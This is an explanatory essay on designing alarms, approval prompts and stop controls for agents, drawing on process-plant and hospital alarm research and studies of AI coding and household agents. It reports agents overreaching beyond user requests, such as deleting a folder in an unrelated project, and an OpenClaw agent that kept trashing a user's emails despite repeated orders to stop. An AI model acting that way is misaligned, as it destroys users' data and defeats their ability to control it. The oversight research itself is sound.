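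Once the vessel was full, liquid flowed through the pressure relief system towards the flare, where refineries burn off excess gas. The liquid overfilled a drum meant to keep it out of the flare, and the drum's outlet pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped, reached an ignition source about 110 metres away and exploded, about five hours after the trouble began.

During those hours, an estimated one alarm or more arrived every two to three seconds, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, an account by a former HSE inspector. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms. Most of the plant's 2,040 alarms had "high" priority, although many were only informative, and nothing distinguished the safety-critical ones. The operators did not notice the liquid building up in the drum. Repairs cost about £48 million.

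Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion. HSE also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification that was not properly assessed, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A clear alarm about the drum might have led the operators to the blocked vessel, but their display would still have shown the vessel's outlet as open. HSE recommended that alarms be limited to the number an operator can effectively monitor, and that the plant's ultimate safety not rely on an operator's response to an alarm.

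### Alarm management in process plants

The accident led HSE to look more critically at alarms and to publish guidance. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* requires every alarm to be useful and relevant to the operator and to have a defined response. The alarm must also come early enough for the operator to carry out that response before conditions get worse. According to Human Factors 101, a signal should not be an alarm if nobody can define a response to it. The signal can still appear elsewhere. EEMUA, an association of equipment users, treats alerts, events and prompts separately from alarms in *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of its widely used guide, usually known as EEMUA 191.

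Engineers apply these rules through alarm rationalisation, in which a team reviews the alarms, decides which to keep and records why. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) suggests starting an existing plant's review with "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. Some switch on and off rapidly because a reading hovers at the threshold. Engineers can stop this with a deadband, a gap between the level that starts an alarm and the level that clears it, or with a short delay. The delay also postpones real alarms, so it has to be short compared with the time operators have to respond.

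The IChemE guidance collects targets from EEMUA 191, the American standard ANSI/ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682:

| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes in stable operation | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |
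| Alarms still active after a long period, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |
| Priorities of the alarms that sound | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | No figure |

The average rate is based on an estimate that an operator needs ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond. An alarm flood begins when alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. At Milford Haven, each of the two operators received alarms at roughly twelve times the rate at which a flood begins.

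These targets are rules of thumb, and the sources don't fully agree on them. For the highest number of alarms in ten minutes, IChemE attributes a looser limit of 20 to EEMUA, while Human Factors 101 reports that EEMUA's target is fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. *Facts at your Fingertips*, in the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, describes ten alarms in ten minutes as manageable only for short periods and only if they are simple. IChemE warns that its benchmarks apply to large plants with central control rooms and need adjusting elsewhere.

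An average alarm rate can also look good when the system fails badly. A twelve-hour shift with 72 alarms meets the target of one every ten minutes even if all 72 arrive together. Some plants miss the target by a wide margin. At the Esso gas plant in Longford, Australia, which had a major accident in 1998, investigators of an earlier incident counted 8,500 alarms in a twelve-hour shift. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reports that about a third of 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals met EEMUA's average for normal operation, so the target was achievable.

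Alarm priorities should show the operator which alarm to deal with first. EEMUA's guide bases them on how severe the consequences would be and how soon they would occur. A high priority doesn't help the operator choose if most alarms have it. Reducing the total number of alarms is not enough either, so the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* includes a method for checking whether each high-priority alarm helps the operator understand the situation.

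Regulators also limit how much safety a plant can claim from an alarm. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that a plant relies on to prevent a major accident needs extra documentation, training, testing and maintenance. If the plant claims that the alarm and the operator together reduce the risk by more than a factor of ten, they must meet the standards for a safety system. A tenfold reduction allows them to fail at most one time in ten. A supervisor who completes each of the four steps from noticing to acting nine times in ten reduces the risk by a factor of only about three. To reach a factor of ten, she would have to complete each step more than 97% of the time, even with perfect hardware.

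### Alarm load in hospitals

Hospitals use sensitive monitors on every patient to detect rare emergencies. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded the monitors in five adult intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only on a screen, but each bed still averaged 187 audible alarms per day, or one every eight minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear alarms at more than twice the average rate that process plants aim for. The researchers reviewed 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them to be false.

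Nurses seem to adapt to alarms that need no action much as laboratory participants do. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) used video to study alarms in a children's hospital and found that nurses responded more slowly when they had been exposed, in the previous two hours, to more of these alarms. The study was observational, so part of the delay may reflect busy periods.

*Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) reports an attempt to reduce the number of alarms on a heart-monitoring ward at Boston Medical Center. Many of the ward's heart-rate warnings stopped by themselves, whether or not anyone had come. The hospital changed the default settings so that heart-rate alarms sounded at the higher priority and required a nurse to respond. Average audible alarms fell 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967. The researchers reported no harm from missed events,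 but such events are rare, and a trial on one ward could easily fail to detect an increase. The trial had no comparison ward, so other changes may have contributed to the drop, but its size suggests that most of the noise came from the default settings.

### What to put in a message and when to send it

The household needs a looser version of these rules, since the resident is not on duty and has no control panel. The assistant should interrupt her only when she has something to do. A more useful alarm than "Leak detected" would be "Water under the kitchen sink since 14:10. The main valve did not close. Turn the brass handle under the stairs." It states what she needs to do and that the automatic response failed, and it gives the time and place so she can judge whether the sensor is reacting to water from mopping. If the valve had closed and the meter showed no flow, an ordinary notification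 would do.

An alarm's sound matters too. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note on human factors, includes questions for companies about whether some alarms are too quiet to hear over background noise and whether others are loud enough to startle operators and make it hard to think. Even at the right volume, a phone that uses the same chime for a leak and a grocery delivery forces the resident to pick it up to find out which it is.

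To time an alarm, the designer can work backwards from the damage. Suppose the heating fails while the family is away, the house cools by one degree an hour, and the pipes are at risk once the temperature indoors drops to 3 degrees. If a neighbour needs three hours to see the message, find the key and restart the boiler, the alarm has to come at 6 degrees at the latest:

alarm temperature = danger temperature + rate of cooling × response time

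A two-hour margin moves the alarm threshold to 8 degrees. An earlier alarm gives the neighbour more time but will go off on more nights when the house would have been fine. The assistant can reduce this trade-off by sending a quiet notification at 10 degrees and an alarm at 8.

A single fault should produce one message where possible. If the router fails, eight devices may go offline, and eight separate messages could make it easy to miss one about water on the floor. IChemE describes a similar problem in industrial plants, where a cause and its effects trigger alarms of similar priority. The assistant could send "Internet down, eight devices offline" and list the devices underneath. It should still send the leak alarm separately, because a leak calls for a different response.

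Sometimes the resident will want to silence an alarm, for example while a plumber is working under the sink. Plant operators can shelve an alarm, which hides it until a time limit expires. A two-hour "pause" button would do the same at home. Without one, she may disconnect the sensor and forget to reconnect it, as people do with smoke alarms.

### Reaching someone who can act

An alarm should go first to a person who can carry out the response. The resident can close a motorised valve from a meeting, but if the motor fails, someone has to turn the brass handle by hand. The assistant should then alert her son at home or the neighbour with a key, and tell her whom it has contacted. EEMUA's guide covers the same problem in remotely operated plants, where staff on site may have to respond to the alarm.

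If nobody responds, the assistant should escalate by contacting someone else or using a more intrusive channel. If the resident and the neighbour each have a 60% chance of seeing a message in time, and those chances are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them will see it. At three in the morning both are probably asleep, so adding the neighbour would help less, and a phone call may help more than messaging a third person. Contacting everyone at once would be faster, but each person might assume that someone else is dealing with it.

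Escalation should not stop just because someone taps "OK". On a traditional alarm panel, acknowledging an alarm silences the sound and stops the light flashing, but the light stays on until the condition returns to normal. The assistant can likewise keep the leak alert on the phone's screen until the meter shows that the water has stopped. If water is still flowing after five minutes, the assistant should contact the next person, even if the resident has acknowledged the alarm.

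### When the channel itself fails

A leak sensor with a dead battery is silent, just like a working sensor on a dry floor. If the sensor is dead 5% of the time and nobody notices, the chance of a leak while the sensor is silent doubles from about one in 20,000 to one in 10,000. That chance is still small, but the sensor offers no protection in a house where its battery has died.

The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a short signal that the sensor sends at regular intervals even when nothing is wrong. If an hourly heartbeat fails to reach the hub (the device that connects the sensor to the internet) three times in a row, the resident gets a message that the sensor is offline. The hub can't report its own failure, so a server outside the house has to monitor the hub's heartbeat. These messages can become nuisance alarms too, especially where the wireless signal is poor. While someone is at home,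 a note in the weekly summary is probably enough, but in an empty house in January a missing heartbeat may justify a call to the neighbour.

A heartbeat shows that the electronics are working, but not that the sensor is still under the sink or that the resident's new phone lets the app make a sound. She can check both by putting a wet cloth on the sensor twice a year and waiting for her phone to ring. The assistant should also check the effect of each command it sends. At Milford Haven the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, and a household app can be wrong in the same way if it displays "valve closed" just because it sent the command. A flow meter that reads zero while a tap is open is better evidence that the valve is closed.

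## Approval requests: what to show, how often to ask, and who else may decide

An approval request protects the resident even when she misses it, because nothing happens until she answers. Its weakness is that she may press "Allow" without working out what she is allowing.

Most companies that sell agents still rely on approval requests. In April 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, by Peiran Wang, Ying Li and Yuan Tian, examined 21 agent products. Fifteen asked people to approve individual actions while the agent worked, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write rules. According to the paper, a single instruction to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts.

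### How software developers answer

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about these prompts and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. One interviewee complained that constant prompts defeat the point of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

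About three-quarters of developers look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Almost all (98.1%) are more willing to let an agent read than take other actions, and 82.2% are more willing to grant permission when it works in an isolated environment. 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never grant administrator rights.

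These are sensible rules of thumb, but they depend on recognising the kind of request. For example, an agent that reads a bank statement is only reading, but it is also handling sensitive data. The answers are also self-reports, so they do not show how well people catch dangerous requests, and a third of respondents admitted that they had become less careful over time.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

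*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the coding agent's developer, describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the experimenters replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

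That drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but part of it could have another cause, because Anthropic does not report how the experimenters chose when to show the dangerous prompt. For example, testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful from the start.

Anthropic ran the same commands past an automated reviewer, a model or program that allows or blocks another system's actions in place of a person. It blocked 937 of them (89%), and its rate did not fall in longer sessions. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

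| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed permission from both the person and the reviewer, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the reviewer alone. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands a day might contribute more, but the experiment did not test that.

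Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because if one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99%. A more informative figure is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task before starting it. The two rates don't measure the same thing, since a user may reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach. Still, people evidently engage with a question about the agent's overall plan when they are already thinking about the task. Wang, Li and Tian propose using that moment to settle ambiguities that would otherwise cause interruptions later.

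Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each one. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Both figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

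All of these results come from a vendor testing its own product. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where deleting a database would not have destroyed anyone's data. Developers may be more careful with their own projects, although they also see far more prompts there.

### What the automated reviewer blocks by mistake

The 89% catch rate means little without the rate of wrongful blocks, since a reviewer that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands. The August report omits this rate, but Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives one and explains how the reviewer works.

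Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder skip the reviewer. Everything else goes to a fast filter, which answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter blocks an action, the model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides. The model is given the user's messages and the agent's intended action, but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision.

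The engineers measured wrongful blocks on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, and misses on 52 real cases of overreach, where an action went beyond what the user asked for.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 0.4% and the 89% also come from different tests, and Anthropic changed the reviewer between them, so nobody has published both rates for one version.

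The household shopping example shows how much wrongful blocks matter. Suppose again that 2% of orders are wrong, a wrong order loses 50 euros and wrongly stopping a good one costs 10 euros. A reviewer with the fast filter's error rates would save 93 cents per order by catching mistakes but lose 83 cents through wrongful blocks, for a net gain of 10 cents. With the full system's error rates, it would catch fewer mistakes, saving 83 cents per order, but lose only 4 cents through wrongful blocks, for a net gain of 79 cents.

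A mistaken block also does less damage if the work can continue. Claude Code tells the agent why it blocked the action, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the person.

### What a request should show

People can't catch a dangerous action that an approval prompt doesn't reveal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and links 31 of them to prompts that showed a command without its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

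Even a complete description of the next step may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file would still break the user's instruction, because the agent copied the raw rows into it several steps earlier.

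Their remedy, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, follows four design principles:

- **Restate the instruction.** The prompt quotes "summary totals only" exactly as the user wrote it, so she doesn't have to remember it.
- **Show the exact action.** The file, the recipient and the tool come from a record of what the system did, since the agent's own description may be wrong. If any of them changes after the approval, the system checks again.
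- **State the combined consequence.** One statement above the buttons explains that the attachment contains data from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give them to the auditor.
- **Make every claim checkable.** The user can open the events behind that statement, and if the record has a gap, the prompt shows the gap.

The ledger doesn't tell the user that the action is forbidden. She still has to compare the consequence with her instruction.

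Hossain and colleagues tested four prompt designs on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per design. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which were unsafe.

| Prompt design | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Questions about the request answered correctly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
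| Details, instruction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consent ledger, with the same facts as the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the same facts around their consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to establish this. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the ledger than with the log (95% interval: 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). For violations that depended on a chain of steps, people did equally badly with both, approving seven of 30.

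The better prompts take about twice as long to answer as a short description, so a person who handles 100 requests a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27. They also seem to make people refuse more legitimate requests. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe. At the rates in the table, people using the ledger would stop about 15 of the 20, compared with nine for the short description, but they would also refuse about 139 legitimate requests instead of 82. In real use, both the refusal rate and the catch rate would probably be lower, because half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which gave them reason to be suspicious. An elaborate prompt is best kept for the few actions in the "ask first" class.

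The consequence statement also has to be true. The program behind the ledger tracks which files came from which data. In a separate test, it correctly flagged 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alerts on 120 harmless actions. It caught 69 of the 80 violations that built up over several steps, but only 16 without its memory of earlier steps. A confidently worded summary that fails to mention the raw rows could make the user less careful than no summary would. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice when the ledger is wrong.

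For the household assistant, the prompt "Send email to landlord?" has the same flaw as "Send report.csv to the auditor?" A better one would read: "You asked: 'Find out what leaving early would cost.' This email gives notice and ends your lease on 30 November. You can't recall it once it is sent." The last sentence follows Salerno and colleagues, who found that developers weigh whether they can undo an action and recommend that prompts show whether they can.

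### What a refusal covers

A person who presses "Deny" may mean several things, and the agent has to guess which. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests while an agent was fixing a fault. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

Agents are designed to look for alternatives when an action is refused, which is often what the user wants. If the resident refuses an order from an expensive shop, the assistant should try a cheaper one. But if she refuses the email to the landlord, she will not want the assistant to text him instead. The prompt could offer both "Don't send this email" and "Don't contact the landlord about the lease". The system would then have to enforce the broader refusal as a standing rule, because an agent that only remembers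 it may reinterpret it later.

### Why people who wrote their own rules blocked less

Standing rules are meant to reduce prompts by letting people decide once, in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared them with two alternatives. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

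In the first group, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed eight actions by itself and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approving every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
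|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, their rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approving every action and 14.5 points lower than with automated review. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

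"Allow" rules let only 15 of the group's 245 cases of overreach run automatically, and "never" rules stopped 31. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the other 199 cases came back to them as prompts, and they approved 133 of those.

Yan did not collect these participants' reasons, so it is unclear why they approved so much more. People who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the remaining prompts went to people who were more open to such actions. This would raise the approval rate, but it can't explain why the group blocked less overreach in total, because that total includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already been careful.

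Participants often chose "ask" partly because a single category could include both actions they wanted and actions they didn't. "Spend money", for example, covered both the airport ride that the participant needed and the lounge pass that she didn't, so neither "allow" nor "never" fitted. Before the day began, participants had judged two sample actions from each category. In 66 cases a participant gave the two samples different answers, and 53 of those cases became "ask" rules. But 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for private information, where every action was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing they needed. They didn't know what requests would come, and "ask" looks like the cautious middle option. It put off the decision until the agent was waiting for an answer. By then people were lenient, and in 24 of 56 cases they approved an action that they had earlier said the agent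 should never take.

Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Yan counted any action the assigned task didn't call for as overreach, including phoning the airport to confirm a flight. All 31 rule-writers who saw that request approved it. The 74% approval rate for reading private messages is harder to see as reasonable, though nobody's real messages were at stake. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rules group after the original random assignment. The result was similar without them, but the group then had only 16 people.

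An automated reviewer loses much of its benefit if it spots a problem and then asks a person who tends to say yes. In the automated-review group, the model referred every case of overreach to the participants, who approved 46.1% of those cases.

### Narrower permissions

People seem more willing to commit themselves when the choice is specific. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system called ConLeash that offers rules at the moment of a request. It describes each action φ by four properties:

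φ = ⟨where it reads, where it sends, how sensitive the data are, what effects it has⟩

An earlier permission φ′ covers the action if the action stays within that permission on all four properties, written φ ⊑ φ′. Suppose an agent wants to search a sales folder for a price list. The user can allow this search once or allow all searches within that folder. If the user allows all of them, later searches there go ahead without a prompt, but a search of the user's whole home directory triggers a new one. An ordinary "always allow" button for the search tool would have allowed both.

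In a study, 16 participants chose "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with ordinary buttons that covered a whole tool. Because of these permissions, 41.9% of the agent's actions needed no new prompt. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash.

Participants in Yan's study had to decide on all spending or all deletion before seeing a single request. ConLeash's users saw a particular file and recipient, and their options widened from there in small steps. This probably explains some of the difference in how willing people were to commit, but the two studies measured different outcomes. Li and colleagues counted how often people chose a lasting permission, not whether they refused when the agent later asked to go beyond it. Yan's results give reason to doubt that people would refuse. Before that study, 13 of the 16 participants had said they used "always allow"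 simply to get rid of prompts. Some ConLeash users may have done the same, although a careless click there permits less.

Yan proposes that after repeated approvals for the same recipient, a system could offer a rule limited to that recipient and ask the user to confirm it.

The confirmation matters because the developers Salerno and colleagues interviewed clicked through familiar prompts out of habit or to meet a deadline. Wang, Li and Tian cite a system that predicted people's approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. If such a system learned from the testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands, it would approve dangerous commands too.

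### Judging danger and knowing what the person wants

Wang, Li and Tian argue that automated reviewers can help people but can't replace them, because actions must be judged against the user's intent, and only the user can supply it. Instructions are imprecise, and some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, where no model can read it, however capable. The user can state it directly, so nothing has to be inferred. A reviewer built on a language model may also share the weaknesses of the agent it checks. All 21 products in their survey kept people involved, and none relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe.

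The appeal to industry practice is already out of date. In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users can still write rules, and repeated blocks still bring the user back into the decision, but a model now makes most of the decisions that used to trigger an approval prompt.

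The argument about direct statements holds for only some kinds of human input. With a rule such as "read only files in the project folder", the user states what they want, and software can check it exactly. A click on "Allow" after 50 earlier prompts is very little evidence of what the user wants. The testers in Anthropic's experiment directly approved commands that almost none of them could have wanted.

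The argument from missing information is much stronger, and the reviewer's mistakes support it. Anthropic's engineers found that in most of the misses they examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a set of proposed code changes, and the reviewer would take this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The engineers tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

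A reviewer can also miss when an action exceeds the user's earlier consent. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions, in which agents went beyond what the user had authorised 291 times. Anthropic's reviewer stopped six of these actions, and ConLeash flagged 278. In one session, the user had authorised work on one project, and the agent later deleted a folder in another. Anthropic's reviewer allowed this as an ordinary operation on local files. The comparison favours ConLeash because its designers also defined what counted as exceeding authorisation, and they acknowledge that Anthropic built its reviewer for a different purpose. But the user would want to know about that deletion, even if it turned out to be harmless.

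Better evidence can help a reviewer judge danger. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the automated reviewer receives a command, a report of its effects, and instructions not to treat the absence of an observed effect as proof of safety. The report addresses the problem with "python3 setup.py", but it doesn't show whether the user meant the old files or all of the files.

It therefore makes sense to let the reviewer block what is clearly dangerous and to ask the person only when the answer depends on something only she knows. Hossain and colleagues suggest a version of this in which the system refers a case to a person when its evidence is incomplete and states what is missing. The system can then ask about the missing fact. A question such as "You asked me to sort out the lease. Do you want to renew it or end it?" is harder to answer by reflex than "Allow this email?" because neither answer simply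 dismisses the prompt. None of these studies compared such questions with ordinary approval buttons.

For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. Its experiment suggests that asking less often will not be enough to make these reviews work, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, before much fatigue could build up.

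## Stopping, taking over and undoing

People approve many actions they should have refused, so they also need ways to interrupt or reverse an action after it has begun. These controls can also cause harm. Suppose the household assistant is switching the home insurance to a cheaper company, and the resident presses "stop" after it has cancelled the old policy but before it has bought the new one. If the assistant stops immediately, the house is left uninsured.

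### Five kinds of override

A pause suspends a task and keeps its place so that it can resume. A stop ends the task. In a takeover, a person continues the task. A veto cancels an action that the system has announced but not begun, and an undo restores an earlier state. Each of these controls should leave the system in a different state.

| Override | State it should leave | When it can be dangerous |
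|---|---|---|
| Pause | No step half done, and a saved place to resume from | The unfinished task can't wait, or the facts change in the meantime |
| Stop | No further actions, including queued and background ones, and a list of what remains unfinished | The system was keeping something safe, such as pipes in a frost |
| Takeover | One party in control, and both know which | The person doesn't yet understand the situation |
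| Veto | Everything as it was before the announcement | Doing nothing causes harm |
| Undo | The earlier state, with unrelated later work intact | Other people have already acted on the change |

Some products offer only one of these. UiPath's *Stopping automations*, a help page for software that automates office work, describes a single control over a running job, a stop that terminates it completely. Users who only want to check a doubtful step have to end the whole run, which gives them a reason to let it continue despite their doubts.

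### Stop categories for machinery

Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* summarises the three stop categories that the electrical standard IEC 60204-1 and its American counterpart NFPA 79 define for industrial machines. A category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts immediately, so the machine comes to rest uncontrolled. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest in a controlled way, then cuts it once the machine is still. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards.

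Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* reports that people often confuse emergency stops with stop categories. An emergency stop is a safety function that a person starts with a single action, usually by hitting a red button, while a stop category describes what the machine does next. According to *Stop Categories*, the standards don't allow category 2 for emergency stops because it leaves the power on, and a machine with live power can still hurt someone. The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on a risk assessment.

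Cutting the power is sometimes more dangerous than leaving it on. A tool that hangs on a vertical axis may fall, so the machine needs a mechanical brake. Other devices need power to stay safe, and *Stop Categories* recommends category 2 for their ordinary stops.

Software has rough equivalents. Immediately killing the agent's process and withdrawing its passwords resembles category 0. Letting it finish the current step before withdrawing them resembles category 1, and leaving it idle but logged in resembles category 2. Category 0 suits an agent that is deleting emails, because halting between two messages makes nothing worse. An assistant that is switching home insurance should have time to complete the purchase. It would be better still to buy the new policy before cancelling the old one, so that the house stays covered whenever the assistant is stopped.

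ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, adds requirements that also suit agents. The 1996 edition required the emergency stop to override every other function and to block any start command until someone reset it (ISO, 1996). The later edition, *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2015), requires a deliberate reset that does not itself restart the machine. An agent would fail these requirements if its owner stopped it at six and it began a scheduled clean-up at midnight without a reset.

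The stop control should also halt the whole machine unless doing so would create a hazard, as the manufacturer Leuze notes. In the house, "stop everything" should end the assistant's shopping, emailing and unlocking, but the thermostat should keep running its normal schedule and the leak sensor should still be able to close the water main.

### How much happens before the stop takes effect

Suppose an agent is deleting five messages a second. Its owner needs 20 seconds to notice, 15 seconds to reach the control and 2 seconds for the halt to take effect. The number of messages gone is:

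deletions = rate × (time to notice + time to reach the control + time to halt)

5 × (20 + 15 + 2) = 185

By this formula, an instant halt would prevent only 10 messages, because most of the delay comes before she presses anything.

| Change to the design | Messages deleted before the halt | Permanently lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 185 | 185 |
| Stop button on the phone, reached in 3 seconds | 125 | 125 |
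| Rate limit of one message a second | 37 | 37 |
| Phone button and rate limit together | 25 | 25 |
| Pause for approval after 50 deletions | 50 | 50 |
| Recycle bin | 185 | None, if she restores them in time |

The phone button shortens only one of the three delays. The rate limit reduces the harm done per second during all three, but it also slows correct work, so clearing 3,000 old messages takes 50 minutes instead of 10. The pause after 50 deletions takes effect ten seconds in, before she has noticed anything, so it protects her even if she is asleep. The recycle bin gives her days instead of seconds to act, provided that the agent can't empty it, but it doesn't reduce the number of deletions.

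### The inbox that went on emptying

In a case from February 2026, the last term in the formula, the time to halt, had no upper limit. Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. She had asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act without her approval. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026).

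Her real inbox was much larger. By her own account, its size triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation so the model can read it all at once, and her instruction got lost. A screenshot described by Willison (2026) shows her asking at 6:00 p.m. what the agent was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile the agent issued more commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of mail to keep. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

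Yue already had her phone in her hand when she noticed the problem, understood it and responded. At the rate in the earlier example, an agent would delete about 900 messages in the three minutes those timestamps cover.

The details come from Yue's own posts. PC Gamer found it odd that she never sent the single word "stop", which would reportedly have worked, and suggested that none of it may have been real. The developers' response makes it more plausible that her messages failed to stop the agent. OpenClaw's release notes (2026) for a test version numbered 24 February list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new phrases that halt the agent. The current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* also contains "stop don't do anything", so all three of her messages should now work.

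### Why the stop has to work outside the agent

If a message to an agent such as OpenClaw exactly matches a stop phrase, the surrounding program aborts the run without consulting the model. By default, any other message sent during a run goes to the model the next time the program calls it. The model may then misread the message or give it too little weight. A deletion loop inside a single command could also finish before the model receives the message.

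Longer lists of stop phrases help, but people in a panic may not use the listed wording. "Stop, those are my tax records" is not a standalone stop phrase, so it would presumably go to the model. If the program halted at every message containing "stop", a request to find the nearest bus stop would end the task. A stop button avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on wording.

Even a recognised stop phrase may not end background processes that the agent has started. OpenClaw's documentation tells users to ask the agent to kill these processes, so stopping them depends on the agent.

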